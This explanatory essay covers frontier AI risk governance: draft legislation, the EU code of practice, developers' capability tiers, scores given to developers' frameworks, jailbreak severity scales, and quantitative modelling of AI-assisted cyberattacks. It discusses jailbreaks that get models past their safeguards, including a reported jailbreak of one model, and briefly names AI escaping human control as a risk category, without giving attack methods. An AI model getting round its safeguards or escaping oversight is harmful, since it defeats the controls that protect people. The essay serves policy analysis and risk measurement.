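Anthropic's draft bill, which the company was showing to American lawmakers in October 2026, instead uses the figures to determine when the government may stop a model. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, and the injuries would have to be severe. The word "imminent" makes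 this test much harder to meet than California's, because a model that will probably help someone build a weapon within two years poses a foreseeable risk but perhaps not an imminent one.

A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The figures in that definition may therefore become a national standard.

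None of these documents sets an acceptable probability. The FAA pairs "catastrophic" with a limit of about one in a billion flight hours. California's law specifies a severity but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". One reader could decide that a 1 in 10 chance of 51 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance both qualify, while another could decide that only the first does. Researchers have proposed numerical limits, but the developers' tiers don't include them.

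The severity figures don't seem to have shaped the tiers either. OpenAI wrote its definition of Critical cyber capabilities for harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. A year later it used practically the same definition for Tier 3 in a document that puts the figure at $1 billion. If the company had derived the definition from the harm, a figure at least a hundred times lower should have produced a different definition.

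### What the European Union's code requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's code of practice. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate may be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and signatories may express it as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other suitable form. Two developers could therefore comply with estimates that nobody can compare.

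The code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates or other measures. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow a safety margin for the limits of their assessment. They set the level of acceptable risk themselves but have to justify it.

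OpenAI's document reflects these requirements. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and it calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds". But the published tiers are descriptions, such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", and contain no measurements. The measurements come from tests, whose cut-offs the document doesn't give.

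Tier 3 for cyber offence has the same definition as Critical, so Astra has reached the highest tier. If the code applies to Astra, OpenAI needs a further tier above Tier 3.

Published frameworks also have legal force in California. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but say it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

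### Compared with what?

Several thresholds measure a model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people could already do. The result depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. For AI research, it uses a 2024 baseline.

A fixed baseline prevents small steps from going unnoticed. Suppose that a series of ten models each raises a novice's chance of success by a quarter:

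Each model compared with the one before: 1.25 times  
Tenth model compared with the original tools: 1.25¹⁰ = 9.3 times

A developer that compares each new model with the best one already on the market could truthfully report ten modest increases in risk while the overall risk rose more than ninefold. If several developers released these models in turn, each would be responsible for only a small part of the rise. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies do measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

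There is still a good argument for the moving baseline. The effect of a new release depends on what people can already do today, rather than what they could do in 2021. If a competitor has already released a model that gives anyone the same help, one company's restrictions may protect hardly anybody and may drive legitimate users to the less careful competitor. Fixed baselines also become harder to use as they age, because researchers have to find out what a novice could do without tools that everyone now has.

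OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline to determine whether a model reaches High in biology, so a competitor's release can't lower the model's capability level. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

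The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as that company weakens its own. If two developers had this rule and a third had no safeguards, both could end up with very weak ones, because each would only have to be slightly stricter than the third. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on what "meaningfully" means.

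### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best on every criterion |
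|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

None of the twelve companies scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. This is consistent with OpenAI's tiers, which don't specify an acceptable probability. Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

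The total is also built from judgements. Stelling and colleagues list subjective scoring among the study's limitations, and they publish a quotation and their reasoning for every rating so that others can check it. Their criteria come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. A framework that protects people in a way the proposal didn't include would get little credit for it.

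The weights matter as well. The 54% is what results from counting the four parts equally:

(75 + 54 + 47 + 39) ÷ 4 = 54%

The figure would be 49% if analysis and evaluation counted for half of the total and the other parts shared the rest, and 61% if governance counted for half. The figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve ratings on each criterion tends to pick ones where the raters were too generous.

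Even with generous ratings and favourable weights, the median would remain far below the combined score of the companies' best commitments. The study rated written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that its models were four times as safe as Cohere's or that its framework removed a third of the risk. The ratings also predate the current version of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

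## Scores and probability estimates for AI risks

A capability tier describes what a model can do, but not the probability or size of the harm. Two groups have tried to rate AI risks with numbers. AI developers have drafted indices that score jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at SaferAI, the non-profit that rated the developers' frameworks, have estimated in dollars how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks.

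### Rating jailbreaks

Jailbreaks range from those that only unlock slightly undesirable answers to those that make a model much more dangerous. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, so that developers and governments could discuss their severity in the same terms. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, followed with version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

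The Forum's framework has four components, each rated from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Component | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | About as capable in attacks as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
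| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to keep steering the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The assessor adds the scores for severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the result. A rating of 0 means that the developer can handle the jailbreak through its normal policies and security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

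Anthropic's draft uses the same four components under slightly different names, although its ratings for capability gain go up to 4. The sum maps to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and the result is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, among other examples, that a publicly shared prompt that works for many kinds of attack is a CJS-4, while an attack example common in tutorials is a CJS-0.

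Anthropic lets assessors raise the final level if the sum understates the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software. They can't lower it. This stops a company from downgrading an inconvenient result after adding up the points, but assessors can still choose lower ratings to begin with.

### Adding the points

Adding ratings makes sense if they are logarithms and one point represents the same multiplying factor on every scale. Anthropic's draft partly meets the first condition, because it describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one before. But that description applies to the final levels, and doesn't establish that a point for discoverability increases the risk by the same factor as a point for capability gain.

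Take two jailbreaks under the Forum's ratings. One is public and easy to use but gives slight help with a single task (1, 0, 3, 3). The other gives nearly the full power of the unprotected model for unrelated kinds of attack, but is hard to find and to use (3, 3, 1, 0). Both add up to 7. Suppose a point for capability gain really means ten times the risk, and a point on any other scale means three times:

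Public jailbreak: 10¹ × 3⁰ × 3³ × 3³ = 7,290  
Hidden jailbreak: 10³ × 3³ × 3¹ × 3⁰ = 81,000

The hidden jailbreak is then about 11 times as serious, although the sums are equal. The Forum's floor and ceiling would help in this case because they give capability gain more influence than a plain sum would. Nobody has yet measured the factors, so how much more influence it should have is a matter of judgement.

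Treating a zero as a special case is easier to justify. On a logarithmic scale, adding zero points is the same as multiplying by one, so a sum can't represent "no additional harm". A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm, however easy it is to find. Both frameworks therefore need a separate rule for this case.

Under that rule, a small difference of opinion about the state of hacking tools can move a jailbreak from near the top of the scale to the bottom. Suppose an assessor rates a jailbreak 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three factors, so that it scores 10 out of 12. A colleague who thinks existing tools are just as good would rate the capability gain 0, and the other nine points would no longer count.

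### A baseline that moves

Both frameworks measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have given attackers a great advantage. The same discovery today would give them zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

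This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it means scores from different years aren't comparable. A developer could report fewer critical jailbreaks each year because attackers' other tools had improved, even if its own models were no safer.

A jailbreak's rating can depend heavily on the baseline, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. The government saw a risk to national security. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could produce the same results. If those tests were right, the capability gain was close to zero, and the jailbreak would probably be rated informational on the draft scale.

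The two sides could have agreed on everything Fable 5 did and still disagreed about how severe it was. Anthropic published its scale just after this dispute, and the scale's baseline favours the company's side. This is a good reason for someone other than the developers to maintain the scale, though it doesn't make the baseline wrong. Resilient Cyber suggests an independent standards group, though its author is a founding member of a project that is building another AI scoring system.

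Resilient Cyber also compares Anthropic's scale with one of its models, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS severity score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A jailbreak score similarly leaves out how the model is used, though the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

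Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, firms that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that CVSS-based strategies require. Users can also check the estimates' accuracy after a month. Developers could test jailbreak scores similarly, by checking whether attackers used high-scoring techniques more often or did more damage with them.

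### From a benchmark to a sum of money

The jailbreak scales rate one weakness at a time. Testing a model's abilities does not provide enough information to estimate the harm from the whole model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, analysing its frequency and analysing its consequences. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, identifies the hazard and covers part of the frequency analysis, but does not cover the consequences.

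*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The first step is to choose scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possibilities in their example. They remove implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favour attacks that have been common. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the final nine.

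The second step is to break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability depends on a series of steps, which the researchers take from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. If every step is necessary, they multiply the probabilities. If either of two independent ways into a system would do, with chances of 20% and 10%, the chance that at least one works is:

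1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

In the third step the researchers estimate the baseline, which is the damage without AI, using past attack rates, incident reports and case studies. With invented numbers, a scenario with three necessary steps might have this baseline:

Attempts: 50 groups × 20 per year = 1,000  
Chance of success: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05  
Expected damage: 1,000 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million per year

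A domain expert reviewed each baseline. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a large error than a small one.

The fourth step is to choose benchmarks that can indicate how much an AI system would help. The cyber study uses Cybench and BountyBench. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard.

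In the fifth step, experts imagine that a certain task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate each factor in the scenario for attackers who have that model. Suppose their answers for one task are:

Attempts: 60 groups × 30 per year = 1,800  
Chance of success: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09  
Expected damage: 1,800 × 0.09 × $1.25 million = about $200 million per year

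The expected damage is four times the baseline, even though none of the four factors has doubled. An assessor who looked at each factor separately could call every increase modest.

The last step combines the estimates with their uncertainty. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers fit a distribution to these answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose mean depends on its lowest, most likely and highest values. If those are 10, 20 and 120 groups:

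Mean: (10 + 4 × 20 + 120) ÷ 6 = 35 groups

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws all the factors from that expert, because one person's answers are related. This preserves disagreement between experts in the final distribution, but it can give one expert a lot of influence over the average. If eight experts expect damage of $20 million a year and a ninth expects $2 billion, the average is $240 million, which is 12 times what eight of the nine expect. Including or excluding the ninth expert could therefore determine whether the estimate exceeds a limit on average damage.

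### Human and simulated experts

Nine cybersecurity experts used a version of the IDEA protocol to estimate AI's effect in one of the nine scenarios. Because a single scenario can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, the researchers used language models as simulated experts to cover more scenarios.

For the simulated panel, Murray and colleagues gave a language model five detailed profiles, such as that of a security tester who breaks into large companies' systems with their permission. Under each profile, the model analysed the benchmark task and then produced an estimate with reasons. The researchers averaged the five estimates. In the cyber study, a human expert checked all the simulated panel's estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

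The human experts differed widely in how confident they were. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a 50% chance can at most double, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement also grew as the benchmark task became harder. The experts were therefore least certain about the most capable models, which are the ones that matter for a safety threshold.

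The simulated experts gave probability estimates close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted a much smaller effect for quantities, and their total risk was lower. The gap between the two panels grew as the task got harder.

The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high levels of capability, but this doesn't make their estimates more reliable. Five profiles of one language model are likely to share its mistakes, so averaging their estimates removes less error than averaging those of five independent people. The simulated panel also gave similar answers when the researchers used two different benchmarks for the same ability, which is evidence that its estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

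In seven of the nine scenarios, the combined models showed more expected damage with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increases, though the pattern varied between scenarios. AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The estimated damage was higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks.

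These results summarize what people and language models expected and don't measure damage that AI has caused. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact values for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones they disagree with.

The "current" systems in the study date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. In principle, an analyst can enter a new model's benchmark score without repeating the whole exercise. But once models solve every task, the researchers need a harder benchmark and a new round of estimates.

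### Risk thresholds

A developer can compare an estimate of a model's expected harm with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the general form of such a limit: an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

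"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" (Koessler et al., 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies first set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those in daily decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, the paper would give risk thresholds a more direct role.

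An invented example shows how this could work. A regulator decides that one AI system may add at most $500 million a year to the expected damage from cybercrime. Analysts think that the scenario they have modelled represents a fifth of that damage, so its share of the limit is $100 million. Their model gives these estimates for a system without safeguards:

| Hardest task the system can solve | Added damage per year |
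|---|---|
| Task 1 | $5 million |
| Task 2 | $20 million |
| Task 3 | $60 million |
| Task 4 | $150 million |
| Task 5 | $400 million |

The capability threshold belongs at task 4, the first level where the added damage exceeds $100 million. From then on, the developer only has to test whether a new system can solve task 4. If it can, the safeguards must remove at least a third of the added damage to bring it from $150 million down to $100 million. A system that can solve task 5 needs safeguards that remove three quarters of the added damage.

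OpenAI doesn't give a calculation of this kind for its High and Critical thresholds. A critic of the example could challenge the limit, the one-fifth share or any row of the table. With a threshold such as "meaningful help", the critic can object to the wording but can't tell how much harm the company was willing to accept.

The example assumes that someone has the authority to choose $500 million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set such limits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would also have the government set the levels. American agencies and national laboratories would jointly write a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. They would specify safeguards for each level, test the levels against real incidents and publish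 them within six months. The word "critical" would then no longer mean different things at different companies. But a hazard scale must still be combined with an estimate of likelihood to set a limit on risk.

A June 2025 memo from Oxford proposes quantitative tiers where analysts can model the risk and scenario-based tiers where they can't. Ordinary cybercrime is a good candidate for quantitative tiers because it has a long record of attacks and losses. An AI system escaping human control is a candidate for scenario-based tiers because there is no comparable record that doesn't involve AI.

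This division seems reasonable, but someone has to decide which risks are ready to be quantified. A developer may prefer whichever format, estimate or description, makes a risk look less serious. Fixing the choice before the developer tests the model would prevent this. A shared label also doesn't make the two kinds of tier comparable. "Tier 3" for cybercrime might mean $1 billion in expected damage, while "tier 3" for loss of control might describe an event whose damage nobody can estimate in dollars.

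### Uncertainty and missing history

The most obvious objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to support any decision. If the estimated added damage ranges from $10 million to $10 billion and the limit is $100 million, the calculation doesn't show whether the model is acceptable. The authors' warning about their numbers supports this objection.

The precision a decision needs depends on the choices available. In the example above, if every estimate is three times too high, the first task with true added damage above $100 million is task 5. If every estimate is three times too low, it is task 3. An error of a factor of three in either direction moves the threshold by only one task, which is useful to know when the alternative is to place it by intuition. A developer that wanted a safety margin could choose task 3.

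Comparisons can also be more reliable than totals. If the analysts overcount attackers tenfold, their estimates of the damage with and without a safeguard are both ten times too high, but the ratio is correct. They can still tell which of two safeguards prevents more of the damage. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose approach Murray and colleagues describe, accept the uncertainty more openly by putting probability and harm into ten levels that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision while still tying each level to a defined number.

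None of this settles the decision when a calculation's range extends from below the limit to above it. The decision then needs a rule, such as requiring the safeguards whenever the upper end of the range is above the limit. An expert panel that rates a model "High" may be just as uncertain about the harm, but the rating doesn't show it.

A second objection is that AI has no accident history to calculate from. Murray and colleagues agree that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes their models hard to validate. They respond by breaking the risk into parts, as engineers do with reactors. There may be no data on attacks by a system that doesn't exist yet, but there are data on how often criminals attack hospitals and what those attacks cost. They also cite work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks.

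The answer is much weaker for rare catastrophes. The absence of attacks sets an upper bound on how likely they have been, but not a very tight one. If a certain kind of biological attack hasn't happened in 30 years, its yearly probability could still have been about 9.5%, because there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ = 0.05

That bound also applies to the past, when attackers had less help from AI. A pump in a new reactor may fail about as often as the same pump in an old one, but there is no similar reason to expect attackers' success rate to stay as low once they have a more capable AI assistant.

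### Attackers who change their plans

A pump doesn't look for another way to fail after an engineer has fixed the first one, but an attacker does. This objection applies to every estimate of what a safeguard achieves. Suppose attackers choose between two methods, with a 20% chance of success for the first and 15% for the second. A safeguard reduces the first to 5%:

If attackers keep using the first method: from 20% to 5%, a reduction of 75%  
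If they switch to the second: from 20% to 15%, a reduction of 25%

The model can allow for this by including both methods and having attackers choose the better one. Murray and colleagues have a rule for such choices, but they treat every route left out of their models as impossible, which they acknowledge is a simplification for a first attempt. They also favour scenarios with historical precedents, which makes their list less likely to include an entirely new kind of attack. They defend this by arguing that new kinds probably account for a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

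Another simplification concerns the number of attackers. More people will probably try an attack if it is more likely to work, but the researchers don't model this link. Suppose there is an even chance that AI makes no difference, and an even chance that it increases both the number of attempts and the success rate tenfold:

Treating the two increases as independent: 5.5 × 5.5 = 30 times the baseline  
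Recognising that they occur together: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 times the baseline

Capability tiers have the same problems, since a company that describes a dangerous ability in advance can also overlook a new method or underestimate how many people would use it. The quantitative model at least gives a reviewer a list of routes to check for gaps. Attackers adapt, which is a good reason to update the list often and to distrust an estimate several AI model generations old.

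### Checking a number

A figure such as $200 million may seem more authoritative than the guesses behind it, and readers tend to remember the figure and forget the warning that came with it. A developer can also understate the result by lowering every input slightly, as an employer near a limit can. If 12 factors are multiplied together, cutting each by 5% reduces the estimate by almost half, and the reviewer who spotted three false probabilities might well have accepted such small cuts. Independent estimates would be better protection than review, because an outsider has no reason to make the same cuts.

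The best reply to the charge that numerical estimates carry false authority is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from a type of attack tenfold, and yearly figures collected in a consistent way show no increase, the researchers have a reason to review their assumptions. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute, because the forecaster can decide afterwards whether the word meant 10% or 300%.

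The result of such a check is usually hard to interpret. Reported damage may stay the same because AI also helped defenders, or because victims stopped reporting attacks. But the model separates the number of attempts from the success rate, so researchers can check each. If attempts rose while the success rate fell, that would suggest that attackers used AI and that defences improved. For a rare catastrophe, researchers could check only some of the components this way.

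Numbers also help experts find out why they disagree. Two people may both call AI's effect on ransomware significant when one expects 20% more damage and the other expects ten times as much. Once they write down their estimates, they may discover that they agree about the chance that an attack succeeds and differ only about how many new attackers will appear. They can then look for evidence on that question.

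Some harms are hard to put into the calculation. The cyber models count economic damage, so they give no direct weight to fear or to a loss of trust in public services. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption, that build up through many indirect effects. A threshold in dollars could lead a company to concentrate on the losses that count towards it. Similarly, a reactor can meet safety goals that cover deaths but not contaminated land.

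The Oxford memo's scenario-based tiers can account for such harms without inventing a price for them. If a harm can be partly quantified, a company can use both tiers and cost estimates. For example, it could set a limit on the expected cost of attacks on hospitals and separately require safeguards against any model that could shut down emergency care across a region.
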